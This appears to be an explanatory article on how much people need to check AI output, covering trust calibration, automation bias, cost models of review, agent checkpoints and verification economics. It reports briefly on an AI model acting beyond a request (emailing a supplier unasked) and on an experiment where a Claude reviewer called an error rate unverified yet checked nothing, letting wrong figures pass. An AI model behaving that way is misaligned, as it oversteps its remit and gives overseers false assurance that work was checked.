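# Model trustworthiness and human oversight: how much checking AI output needs, and why people check too little

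## What trustworthiness, trust and oversight mean

Human oversight of AI means people checking the work of AI systems. They may read what a model has written before using it, approve what it proposes to do, or watch it run and stop it when it goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. A model that is sometimes wrong is useful only if somebody catches its errors or the errors do little harm. How much checking the work needs therefore depends on how reliable the model is, and the checking uses up some of the time the model saved. Engineers and psychologists met the same problem in cockpits and process plants decades before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

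Suppose a purchasing manager has to sign a forty-page supply contract by the end of the day. An AI model has drafted a one-page summary, which lists a three-year term, a fixed price and a sixty-day notice period. The summary takes three minutes to read and the contract takes two hours. The manager can rely on the summary alone, read the whole contract, or check a few clauses in the contract before signing.

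### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

The likely quality of the summary depends on the model and the kind of contract, regardless of what the manager thinks. A model's *reliability* is how often its output is acceptable on a given kind of task, including across repeated tries. In this example, it is the share of summaries a competent lawyer would pass, counted over many contracts and several runs on each. *Trustworthiness* combines reliability with honest reporting and staying within the request. A model that marks an unreadable pricing schedule as unreadable is more trustworthy than an equally accurate one that guesses at the figures. Emailing the supplier without being asked would make a model less trustworthy, even if it had also summarised the contract.

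A summary can also be correct in every sentence and leave out something its reader needs. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this kind of omission on medical text. Shin built 64 radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, and gave them to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models named the second finding almost every time when told to report all clinically significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule. The scenarios came from templates, and the gap ran from minimal to complete across the study's seven models, so the percentages do not carry over to contracts, though the pattern plausibly does. If the manager asked for "the commercial terms", the summary may leave out an automatic renewal in clause 31 that the same model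 would have listed if asked a broader question. Checking each sentence of the summary against the contract would not reveal the omission.

*Trust* is the manager's expectation that the model will do well, which may not match the model's trustworthiness. *Reliance* is acting on the output, whatever the manager believes about it. This distinction owes much to Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the act of depending on someone. Lee and See put these in a sequence in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill all affect whether trust leads to reliance. The manager may doubt the summary but sign anyway because the supplier's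 offer expires at five o'clock, or may believe the summary but still read the contract because company policy requires it. A survey of how much people trust a model is therefore weak evidence of how they use it.

*Calibrated trust* matches the model's actual reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also define two properties that an overall match between trust and reliability can hide. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the model handles standard purchase orders almost perfectly but makes mistakes on negotiated contracts, a manager who is about equally confident in both has poor resolution, even if that confidence is right on average. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. A manager whose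 trust is specific might trust the model on dates but not on liability, and reassess that trust after a software update.

Lee and See describe three kinds of information people need to calibrate their trust: performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. The manager probably has only performance information, such as fifty earlier summaries that seemed fine. But if nobody read those fifty contracts, "seemed fine" means only that no trouble has surfaced yet. People who rely on a system without checking it stop collecting evidence about whether their reliance is justified.

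### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Over-reliance* is accepting output that is wrong, or checking less than the stakes and error rate justify. *Under-reliance* is rejecting or redoing output that was right, as when the manager spends two hours confirming a faultless summary of a low-risk contract. Either kind of over-reliance can occur without the other. A manager who checks as carefully as the contract deserves may still miss an error, and one who checks nothing may happen to receive a correct summary. Experimenters can count accepted errors because they planted them or know the right answer, but an employer judging a member of staff usually has to ask whether the amount of checking was sensible.

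Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that an operator chooses to turn a system on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, and disuse means neglecting or underusing it. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers set a warning's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. People would be prone to neglect a contract tool for the same reason if it marked twenty clauses as risky in every document and nearly all of them were harmless.

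Their fourth term, abuse, shifts responsibility away from the operator. It occurs when designers automate functions, and managers introduce that automation, without due regard for its effect on human performance. The person's job then becomes a by-product of the automation. If the firm buys the summariser, triples the number of contracts the manager handles and still requires the manager's signature, the firm is partly responsible for the manager's failure to read them.

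### Not looking, looking and deferring, and choosing not to look

*Complacency* is monitoring an automated system less than is warranted because it has usually worked. The complacent manager never opens the contract, since the last fifty gave no trouble. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, and so following wrong advice or missing what the machine missed. A manager with this bias might open the contract but read an ambiguous notice clause as sixty days because the summary gives that figure, or check only the clauses the summary cites and never reach clause 31. Parasuraman and Riley made much the same distinction when they wrote that misuse can produce failures of monitoring or decision biases. The distinction matters for remedies, because a reminder to open the contract might help the complacent manager but would not help one who already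 has it open.

If the contract were instead for office plants, worth a few hundred dollars a year and cancellable at any time, the manager might sign it without reading it. Two hours of reading would cost more than any likely mistake, so this would be neither complacency nor bias. An observer would see the manager sign an unread contract in both cases, so calling either one complacent requires a standard for how much checking would have been right. Cost models derive that standard from the error rate, the damage an error does and the cost of a check. Aviation researchers faced the same problem, because a pilot who seldom checks a gauge may be negligent or efficient. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* defines how an operator in a flight simulation should ideally divide attention among several tasks, one of them automated, and calculates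 a cost for how each participant actually divided it.

People sometimes decide to accept AI output without evaluating it carefully, and sometimes do so without realizing it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI about times they had done this. Several said they had chosen to, depending on the stakes. One would not use the model's output directly in high-priority work but accepted it readily elsewhere. Others noticed only afterwards. One said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly", and another recalled paying attention only when the AI cited an article that did not exist. These interviews show that both things happen, but not how often.

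Dissanayake and colleagues use "effective oversight" to mean recognising when closer evaluation is needed and re-engaging at that moment, so oversight can be effective even if nobody reads the plant contract. They also distinguish involvement from evaluation. Some of their interviewees kept prompting and approving through long sessions but checked only whether the final result worked. The number of clicks or messages in a log is therefore poor evidence that anyone examined the substance.

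### Forms of review

*Review* is checking an output or proposed action before it takes effect. A person or an *automated reviewer* (a second model, a test suite or a proof checker) can do it. In a small trial of 24 scenarios, Shin gave a second model open-ended instructions to review the first model's answers, and it restored every finding the first model had omitted.

Two rates measure how well review works. The *detection rate* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and the *residual error rate* is the share of all outputs that are wrong and pass review. If ten summaries in a hundred are wrong and the manager catches eight, the detection rate is 80% and the residual error rate is 2%.

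Reviewing every output means reading every contract. This protects best if the reader stays alert, but it takes up most of the time the model saved. Reviewing a sample, say one contract in ten, gives an estimate of how often the model errs, but errors in the other nine go through. An employer can also test how well the reviewer catches errors by placing a known mistake, called a *seeded error*, among the real summaries. *Cognitive forcing* is a procedure that makes people think before they accept advice. For instance, the manager might have to write down the notice period from the contract before seeing the model's answer.

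Other forms of oversight apply when the model acts as well as writes. An AI agent, a system that carries out many steps with software tools, might propose amendments, send them to the supplier and file the signed copy. Under approval of single actions, the agent stops before each consequential step and the manager allows or refuses it. Each decision is small, but there may be dozens, and the manager can't judge one without knowing what the others were for. Approval of plans replaces these with one decision at the start. This takes less attention but relies on the agent following the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that it would.

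Under monitoring with power to intervene, the agent acts without advance permission while the manager watches and can stop it. Strictly speaking, this is oversight without review, since an action takes effect unless someone stops it in time. For example, an email to the supplier will have gone out before the manager has finished reading it.

A firm that says it has a "human in the loop" could have any of these arrangements. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three traditions that have since merged: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses can become training data. By their account, the European Union's AI Act calls for overseers who can watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and over-reliance, interpret outputs, and intervene in, override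 or disregard what the system does. They object that governance frameworks barely address whether anyone can realistically do this at each decision point.

### Why better automation makes harder work for the overseer

That objection goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper about the control rooms of industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable try to remove the operator, but still leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

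Bainbridge called monitoring the computer an "impossible task". The plant installed the computer because it makes decisions better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether those decisions are right. Nobody can work through the computer's rules as fast as it does, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Operators also won't monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They can also press an approval button without checking what they are approving.

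Taking over raises a different problem, because skill fades without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the experience of operators who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. A manager who read contracts for fifteen years before the summariser arrived knows where to look for renewal clauses, but a successor who has only read summaries may not. Bainbridge suggested that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training that person.

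The parallel with contracts is imperfect, because an operator has to respond quickly when a plant is in trouble, while a manager can take time over a contract. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. The manager's difficulty comes more from motive and habit than from time pressure. Someone supervising a fast-moving agent is in a position more like the plant operator's.

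In both settings, higher reliability reduces the need for review, because fewer outputs contain errors. It also reduces the quality of review, because attention falls when there is rarely anything to find, as laboratory studies of monitoring have shown, and because unused skill decays. Suppose the summariser improves from ten wrong summaries in a hundred to two, and the manager notices and stops opening contracts. The detection rate drops from 80% to zero, so two wrong summaries in every hundred still get through to signing, as many as before. The firm saves the manager's reading time but is no safer. If the manager had still caught half of the errors, the number getting through would have halved.

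## Cost models of how much checking a given error rate calls for

Cost models calculate how much checking is worthwhile by measuring the reviewer's time and the damage from errors in the same unit. Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute gives the simplest one in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). Frey treats net productivity as the time saved by generating a draft minus the "verification tax", the time spent making sure the draft is trustworthy. This leaves out the work of fixing the errors people catch and the damage from the errors they miss, but a few more terms can account for both.

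### The basic model

Take another of the purchasing manager's jobs, comparing several suppliers' bids and recommending one. An AI model drafts the comparison, and some drafts contain a mistake that would lead the firm to choose the wrong bid. Six quantities describe the job:

- *e* is the error rate, the share of drafts with such a mistake.
- *g* is the time it takes to instruct the AI, here 5 minutes.
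- *v* is the time it takes to review a draft, here 20 minutes.
- *h* is the time it takes to do the comparison by hand, or to redo it, here 60 minutes.
- *L* is the loss when a mistake slips through, here 600 minutes of people's time spent undoing a bad order.
- *d* is the manager's detection rate, here 80%.

A manager who uses every draft unread spends *g* minutes on each, and mistakes cost the firm another *eL* minutes on average:

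*g* + *eL*

Review adds *v* minutes to every draft. Of the drafts that are wrong, the manager catches a share *d* and redoes them at a cost of *h* each, and misses the rest at a cost of *L* each:

*g* + *v* + *e*[*dh* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

If one draft in ten is wrong, using a draft unread takes 65 minutes on average, including time lost to mistakes. Using a reviewed draft takes 41.8, and doing the comparison by hand takes 60. Review makes the AI worth using, but the saving over manual work is only 18 minutes, about half of the 35 that Frey's subtraction would give. Redoing the drafts that fail review takes an average of 4.8 minutes per task, and the mistakes the manager misses add another 12. If the AI improves until only one draft in fifty is wrong, a draft takes 28.4 minutes with review and 17 without, so checking takes more time than it saves.

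Comparing the two formulas gives the error rate at which review begins to pay. Reviewing a draft catches a mistake with probability *ed*, and each catch saves *L* − *h*, because the firm avoids the loss but the manager still has to redo the work. Review is worthwhile when this expected saving exceeds the time it takes, which means when

*e* > *v* / (*d*(*L* − *h*))

With the numbers above, the threshold is 4.6%. If more than about 21% of drafts are wrong, the manager is better off skipping the AI and doing the comparison by hand.

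How much time an AI saves a firm depends on whether the manager's trust matches the AI's reliability. A manager who trusts the AI and skips review when 10% of drafts are wrong wastes 23 minutes of the firm's time per task, and one who distrusts it and reviews everything when only 2% are wrong wastes 11.

Improving the AI can't by itself remove the time that review takes. Even if every draft were perfect, instructing the AI and reading the result would take 25 minutes, so a manager who reviews everything can work at most 2.4 times as fast as by hand. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, makes the same calculation for GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. Experts need 404 minutes to do a GDPval task and 109 to review one, which gives a ceiling of about 3.7 times. The ratio of *v* to *h* matters more than either number alone. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on regulated firms,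 contrasts extracting fields from documents, where checking takes much less effort than producing, with judgement-heavy work, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. If the bid comparison took 50 minutes to check, a perfect AI would save the manager five minutes.

### False alarms, human error and rare disasters

The model assumes that the manager never rejects a good draft. If the manager wrongly redoes one good draft in ten, the expected time per reviewed draft rises from 41.8 to 47.2 minutes at a 10% error rate, and the error rate above which review is worthwhile rises from 4.6% to 5.9%. Reviewers who catch more errors may also raise more false alarms. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. With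 a conventional prompt, volunteers denied 45.0% of the forbidden actions and 8% of the legitimate ones, taking a median of 16.3 seconds per decision. With a screen that restated the user's instructions and spelled out the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps, they denied 75.8% of the forbidden actions and 14% of the legitimate ones, taking a median of 33.2 seconds.

The extra seconds alone do not explain the better detection, since the groups also saw different information. A third group, shown the same facts in a plain chronological log, took even longer (38.6 seconds) and approved 32.5% of the forbidden actions. The difference between the log and the clearer screen could be due to chance, but it suggests that *v* and *d* depend on how a firm presents the work as well as on how hard the reviewer tries.

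The 60-minute figure leaves out the mistakes people make when they do the work by hand. If the manager's own comparisons are wrong 2% of the time, each one effectively takes 72 minutes once those errors are counted. This favours the AI, which can be an improvement without being faultless.

Rare disasters, by contrast, are a reason to check more. *L* is an average, so it can hide a small chance of an enormous loss. Suppose one draft in 100,000 led to a mistake that took 100,000 hours to undo. That would add 60 minutes to the expected cost of every unread draft, as much as doing the whole job by hand, yet the firm's records would probably show no such mistake. Averages are also a poor guide to a loss that would bankrupt the firm, because a bankrupt firm has no later tasks to make up the loss.

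### When the reviewer catches less

Suppose the manager still spends 20 minutes on each draft but, after months with few mistakes to find, reads inattentively and catches only 30% of them. At a 10% error rate, a reviewed draft then takes an average of 68.8 minutes, which is longer than either using the draft unread or doing the job by hand.

| Error rate | Use unread | Review, catching 80% | Review, catching 30% | Do by hand |
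|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65 | 41.8 | 68.8 | 60 |
| 5% | 35 | 33.4 | 46.9 | 60 |
| 2% | 17 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 60 |

*Minutes per task, including the expected cost of mistakes.*

If the manager catches 30% of mistakes, reviewing drafts beats using them unread only when more than 12.3% of them are wrong, and at those error rates working by hand is better still, so review is never the best choice. In this example, review can be the best choice only if the manager catches at least 40% of mistakes. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) reports a similar result for readers who can ignore an AI's output, trust it or verify it. Above a certain cost of checking, verifying is never the best of the three.

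Weaker review can also more than cancel an improvement in the AI. The residual error rate is *e*(1 − *d*), which starts at 2% here. If the AI's error rate halves to 5% but detection falls to 30%, the residual rate rises to 3.5%, and the total per task rises from 41.8 to 46.9 minutes. To keep the residual rate from rising, the manager would have to catch at least 60% of mistakes.

This example assumes that the manager reads for the full 20 minutes but pays poor attention. A manager who loses interest may instead skim for five minutes. If a skim also catches 30% of errors, the total at a 5% error rate is 31.9 minutes per draft, slightly better than with a careful review. At a 10% error rate, the total with a skim is 53.8 minutes, and a careful review is much better. Whether brief checking is a mistake therefore depends on the error rate, and a fuller model has to let the reviewer choose how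 long to look.

### How long to check

Lijo builds such a model with a law from naval search theory. If a draft contains a mistake, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. The chance of finding the mistake in each additional minute is lower than in the one before. The reviewer should stop when one more minute of checking would prevent less than a minute of expected loss. Lijo derives a threshold error rate, κ/(*L* − *h*) in the notation used above, below which checking is not worthwhile. Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the error rate to the threshold.

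In the bid example, catching 80% of mistakes in 20 minutes implies that κ is 12.4 minutes, which puts the threshold at 2.3%. This is lower than the earlier 4.6% because the manager can now make a short check instead of choosing between 20 minutes and none. At a 10% error rate, the manager should read for 18 minutes and catch 77% of mistakes. At 5%, the manager should read for a little under 10 minutes and catch 54%. Both checks leave a residual error rate of 2.3%. As the AI improves, an ideal reviewer spends less time checking and the residual error rate stays the same, until the AI's error rate falls below the threshold and the reviewer stops checking.

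A falling detection rate therefore doesn't by itself show complacency. When the AI's error rate halves from 10% to 5%, the ideal reviewer's detection rate also drops, from 77% to 54%. A manager whose detection rate drops to 30% is checking too little, as the rise in the residual error rate above 2.3% shows.

Checking time also falls more slowly than the error rate. As long as checking is still worthwhile, cutting errors from 10% to 1% saves the same number of minutes of checking as cutting them from 1% to 0.1%, though the first improvement removes far more errors. Lijo also uses the model to estimate how much time overconfidence wastes. In an example where a mistake takes five minutes to find on average and ten hours to undo, a reviewer who believes the AI to be ten times more reliable than it is spends about 12 fewer minutes checking each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra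 mistakes are counted. Underestimating the AI's reliability by the same factor wastes about a fifth as much time. This favors erring on the side of distrust when the error rate is uncertain.

The exact figures depend on the search law and on other assumptions, such as at most one mistake per draft and no false alarms. The logarithmic rule fails under other search laws, but Lijo proves that an overconfident reviewer still checks no more than a well-informed one and lets through at least as many mistakes.

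Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers. A Claude model checked short briefs of nine financial figures, some containing one seeded error, against company filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either all nine figures or none. When 30% of drafts were wrong but the instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment used one model,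 which was told how much time lookups and missed errors took, and it is not evidence of how people behave.

### When the loss falls on somebody else

A reviewer may also check too little because someone else bears the consequences of the mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. The worker weighs effort against personal gain or loss, while the institution has its own stakes in the outcome. Because the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A small difference in the ability to spot errors can therefore lead one worker to check carefully and a nearly identical one not to check at all.

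The bid example shows how a better AI can then lead to worse work. Suppose a mistake takes up 600 minutes of the firm's time, but the manager loses only 200 of them, and the warehouse and the finance department lose the rest. When 20% of drafts are wrong, the manager spends an average of 42.6 minutes per task if they review the draft and 45 if they use it unread, including time lost to mistakes. The manager therefore reviews, and 4% of drafts go through with a mistake. When the AI's error rate falls to 10%, the averages are 33.8 minutes with review and 25 without, so the manager stops reviewing and 10% of drafts go through with a mistake. The firm's average total time per task rises from 58.6 minutes to 65.

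Nobody in this model is biased or inattentive, so training the manager to resist automation bias would not help. Making checks easier might help, as might giving the manager a larger share of the loss. Huang and colleagues caution that changes to incentives do not always move quality in the intended direction. They also find that access to AI widens the gap between workers, since those who are good at spotting errors become more valuable to the institution and those who are bad at it may become less valuable.

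### Reviewing what a flag picks out

A firm can also save time by reviewing only the riskier drafts. Suppose a warning flag marks 20% of drafts, and those hold 80% of the mistakes. In a hundred drafts with ten mistakes, 20 are flagged and eight of those are wrong. The manager reviews only these 20 and catches 6.4 of the eight mistakes on average. The other 1.6 go through, along with the two in unflagged drafts. The average time falls from 41.8 minutes to 34.4.

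This is because 40% of flagged drafts are wrong, far above the earlier threshold of 4.6%, while only 2.5% of the rest are, which is below it. However, reviewing only the flagged drafts raises the residual error rate from 2% to 3.6%, so the firm saves time by accepting more mistakes. If a mistake cost twice as much, the threshold would drop to 2.2%, and the unflagged drafts would be worth reviewing too. Reviewing only the flagged drafts also costs more than reviewing everything if that 20% of drafts contains less than about 63% of the mistakes.

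*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this kind of scheme for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was capable of detecting, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the study's target, and adding ordinary review brought 25. When the AI flagged all the errors it could detect, the counts rose to 21 and 27. Ordinary review helps because it can find errors in unflagged cases, including types of error that the AI can't detect. The reviewers' success in correcting flagged errors mattered about as much as the AI's success in flagging them. When the share they corrected rose from 60% to 100%, the count rose from 17 to 21 with review of flagged cases alone, and from 24 to 27 with ordinary review added.

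### Sampling, and how long a good record lasts

All these calculations depend on an error rate, which the firm has to estimate by checking drafts. If one draft in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of checking *n* drafts and finding no mistake is 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% at about 3,000. The firm therefore needs about 3,000 clean checks in a row to be 95% confident that errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000. At 20 minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of work. If one of the checks finds a mistake, the total needed rises to about 4,700. For other error rates, the number of clean checks needed is about three divided by the rate.

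Few tasks call for such a low rate. To stop reviewing bid comparisons, the manager only has to show that fewer than 4.6% are wrong, which takes 64 checks that find no errors. Lijo thus ties the sample size to the stakes, and a firm can skip review only after it has checked enough outputs. The calculations assume that the reviewer catches every mistake. A reviewer who catches 80% of them needs 80 error-free checks instead of 64, and an inattentive one could certify a bad model by failing to notice its errors.

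Firms can also overestimate an AI's reliability if they use the same sample to choose which tasks to exempt from review and to measure how well the AI does on them. Lijo gives an example in which an AI is right 80% of the time on every kind of task and a firm checks ten drafts of each kind. By luck, about 38% of the kinds score nine or ten out of ten. If the firm exempted those kinds, it would record the AI as 93% reliable on them, when it is still 80% reliable. Checking new drafts of those kinds would reveal the true figure.

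A reader learns even less from spot-checking a single long document. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) treats a document as a set of claims and assumes the reader checks a few at random. If a report makes 100 claims and two are false, a reader who checks ten will find nothing wrong 81% of the time. If the reader initially thought the report was equally likely to have no false claims or two, finding no errors in those ten should raise their confidence that it is sound from 50% to only 55%.

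A clean record applies only to the AI model and the kind of work that the firm checked. An update may make the model better at most tasks but worse at one, and the 3,000 earlier checks can't show which one. They are still a reason to expect a similar error rate, but the 95% guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also stops applying if the work changes, even if the AI stays the same. Suppose all 3,000 checks were on standard bids, and one bid in twenty is now an unusual one that the AI gets wrong 10% of the time. The unusual bids alone would produce 5 errors per 1,000 bids, five times the limit that the record seemed to establish.

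*The Verification Tax* (2026) gives a rough formula for when to repeat an audit of a model's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The time an audit stays valid equals the calibration error the auditor can tolerate divided by the rate at which calibration drifts. If the auditor can tolerate two percentage points of error and calibration worsens by half a point a month, the audit stays valid for four months. The paper's own estimates range from months in medicine to hours in financial trading.

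### How often an agent should stop and ask

When an agent works through many steps, the timing of review matters as well as the amount. A user who looks only at the end may find that a mistake in step two has spoiled everything after it, and one who approves every step might as well do the task alone. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate where to put checkpoints between these extremes in *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks. The participants usually checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went back through the steps to diagnose the fault, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

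The model gives each step its own probability of success and assumes that once one step goes wrong, everything after it is wrong. The expected time from one checkpoint to the end of the task, given the position of the next, has these parts:

- the time the user takes to confirm the state at the next checkpoint
- the probability that every step since the last checkpoint was right, multiplied by the shortest expected time for the rest of the task
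- for each step where the first mistake might have occurred, the probability that it did, multiplied by the time to find it, explain the correction, redo the steps from there to the checkpoint and finish the task

A program works backwards from the final step and finds the set of checkpoints with the lowest total.

A check is worth making if it saves more time on average than it takes. Suppose an agent gets its first step wrong one time in eight, and checking that step takes the user ten seconds. If the agent would go on to spend 200 seconds building on the step, the check saves 25 seconds on average. If only 20 seconds of work follow, it saves 2.5 seconds, which is less than the check takes. Fewer checks are also needed as the agent becomes more reliable. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after almost every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, and a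 single check at the end when they succeeded 99% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the schedule cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred it. The schedule saved about 29% of the time when the agent's mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when the mistake came late.

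The model treats a step as correct once the user has confirmed it, which amounts to setting *d* at 100%. But in 5 of the 40 trials in the first study, participants failed to identify a mistake. In the main test, six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so people had good reason to stay alert. Someone supervising an agent that rarely fails would have less reason to, and may miss a larger share of mistakes at the few remaining checkpoints.

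The schedule also minimises time but ignores harm. A wrong item in a shopping cart takes a few seconds to fix, but emailing the wrong supplier or deleting a file may be impossible to undo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for such harm and require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

### Whether human verification becomes the scarce input

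Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the comparison from one person's work to the whole economy. They argue that as AI makes tasks cheap to carry out, growth comes to depend on how much of the output people can verify. In their model, the cost to automate a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify it is an expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to learn the true outcome, and divided by the expert's accumulated experience. A compiler exposes some programming errors in milliseconds, but it can take years to learn whether a venture capital investment was good.

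Firms automate a task if automation costs less than a worker's wage, and verify the work if verification costs less than a budget that reflects the stakes. These two conditions sort tasks into four zones. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify are in the "safe industrial zone". In the "runaway risk zone", automation is cheap but verification costs too much, and firms deploy AI unverified because they keep the savings while others bear part of the damage. Tasks that remain too expensive to automate fall into an "artisan" zone if people can verify them and a "pure tacit" zone if they can't.

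More computing power moves tasks into the zones where automation is cheap, but doesn't make them easier to verify. A manager who only reviewed bid comparisons could check 24 in an eight-hour day, whether the AI drafted 30 or 3,000. *NOVA* (2026) derives a similar limit for AI systems that search for new knowledge. When verifying a candidate takes far more resources than generating it, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many candidates the system can verify.

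Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of verification to shrink. Firms that automate junior work stop training people who would later be experienced enough to check the AI's output, which they call the "missing junior loop". Experts who correct that output also produce training data that makes it cheaper to replace them with the next version of the AI.

One weakness of the argument is that its production formula counts only verified AI labour as productive. But unverified output can be well worth having if errors are rare and do little enough harm. In the bid example, drafts that are wrong 2% of the time take an average of 17 minutes each when used unread, counting the time lost to mistakes, against 60 for manual work. Catalini and colleagues partly address this. In their model, unverified work does less harm as AI systems become better aligned with what people want, and they accept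 that firms will have to sample output instead of checking everything. Much then depends on whether error rates fall faster than the volume of work and the stakes rise, which they do not estimate.

Some verification also takes less effort than it used to. Catalini and colleagues themselves name protein folding and mathematical proof as areas where checking an answer is much easier than understanding how the AI found it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that such areas are few. It defines a good verifier as one that is accurate, takes much less effort than producing the answer, and is hard to fool, even for a system trained to fool it. The paper finds such verifiers only where formal rules determine whether an answer is correct, as in proof checking, running programs and games. A supply contract falls outside these areas, although software could check the arithmetic in a bid comparison.

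AI could also do the checking. Catalini and colleagues argue that an AI reviewer will tend to share the blind spots of the AI it reviews, and their model includes a penalty for this, which they assume is large. Much of their conclusion depends on that assumption, which should be tested by measuring how often two models make the same errors. In Shin's small trial, the second model did not share the first one's omissions.

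*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) agrees that human effort remains the limit, but argues that part of this effort goes into specifying what the AI should produce. People would still have to do this if checking were perfectly automated, and for new kinds of work the effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. In the basic model, *g* would remain after *v* had fallen to zero. If this is right, staff at firms that invest only in verification will end up spending most of their time writing instructions.

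*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) argues that people must stay involved even if AI becomes better than they are at verifying research, because scientific claims enter a shared record that people and institutions have to answer for. The same could be said of a contract. But a person can answer for work without reading all of it, as an insurer does, if someone has sampled enough of it to know how often it goes wrong and what a mistake costs.

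## Measurements of how often models err and whether they say so

To decide how much of a model's output to check, people need its error rate on the task at hand, which can differ greatly from its error rate on other tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 93.4% of elementary questions correctly on a single try. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on real freelance projects, it succeeded 41.3% of the time, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher on the elementary questions (96.8%) but about half as high on the projects (20.8%). The purchasing manager can't work out from any of these figures how often a bid comparison will be wrong.

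Even an error rate measured on bid comparisons would not show how predictable the errors are. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 comparisons right. One gets the same ten wrong on every run, all of them bids in foreign currencies, so the manager can catch its mistakes by checking those bids. The other has about a one in ten chance of getting any comparison wrong. All of its answers are equally likely to be wrong, but running it several times and comparing the results would expose many of its mistakes.

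Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to separate four properties from average accuracy:

- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs of the same task turn out the same way.
- *Robustness* is whether the agent still succeeds when someone rewords the request, reformats the data or breaks a tool.
- *Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
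- *Safety*, in their narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in nine of ten runs scores 0.64, and one that succeeds in half of them scores 0. An agent that fails every run scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

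### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of the 136 original questions has three variants that change names, order or layout but not the task, for a total of 544 questions. At least three of four people, working without tools, solved each original. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question.

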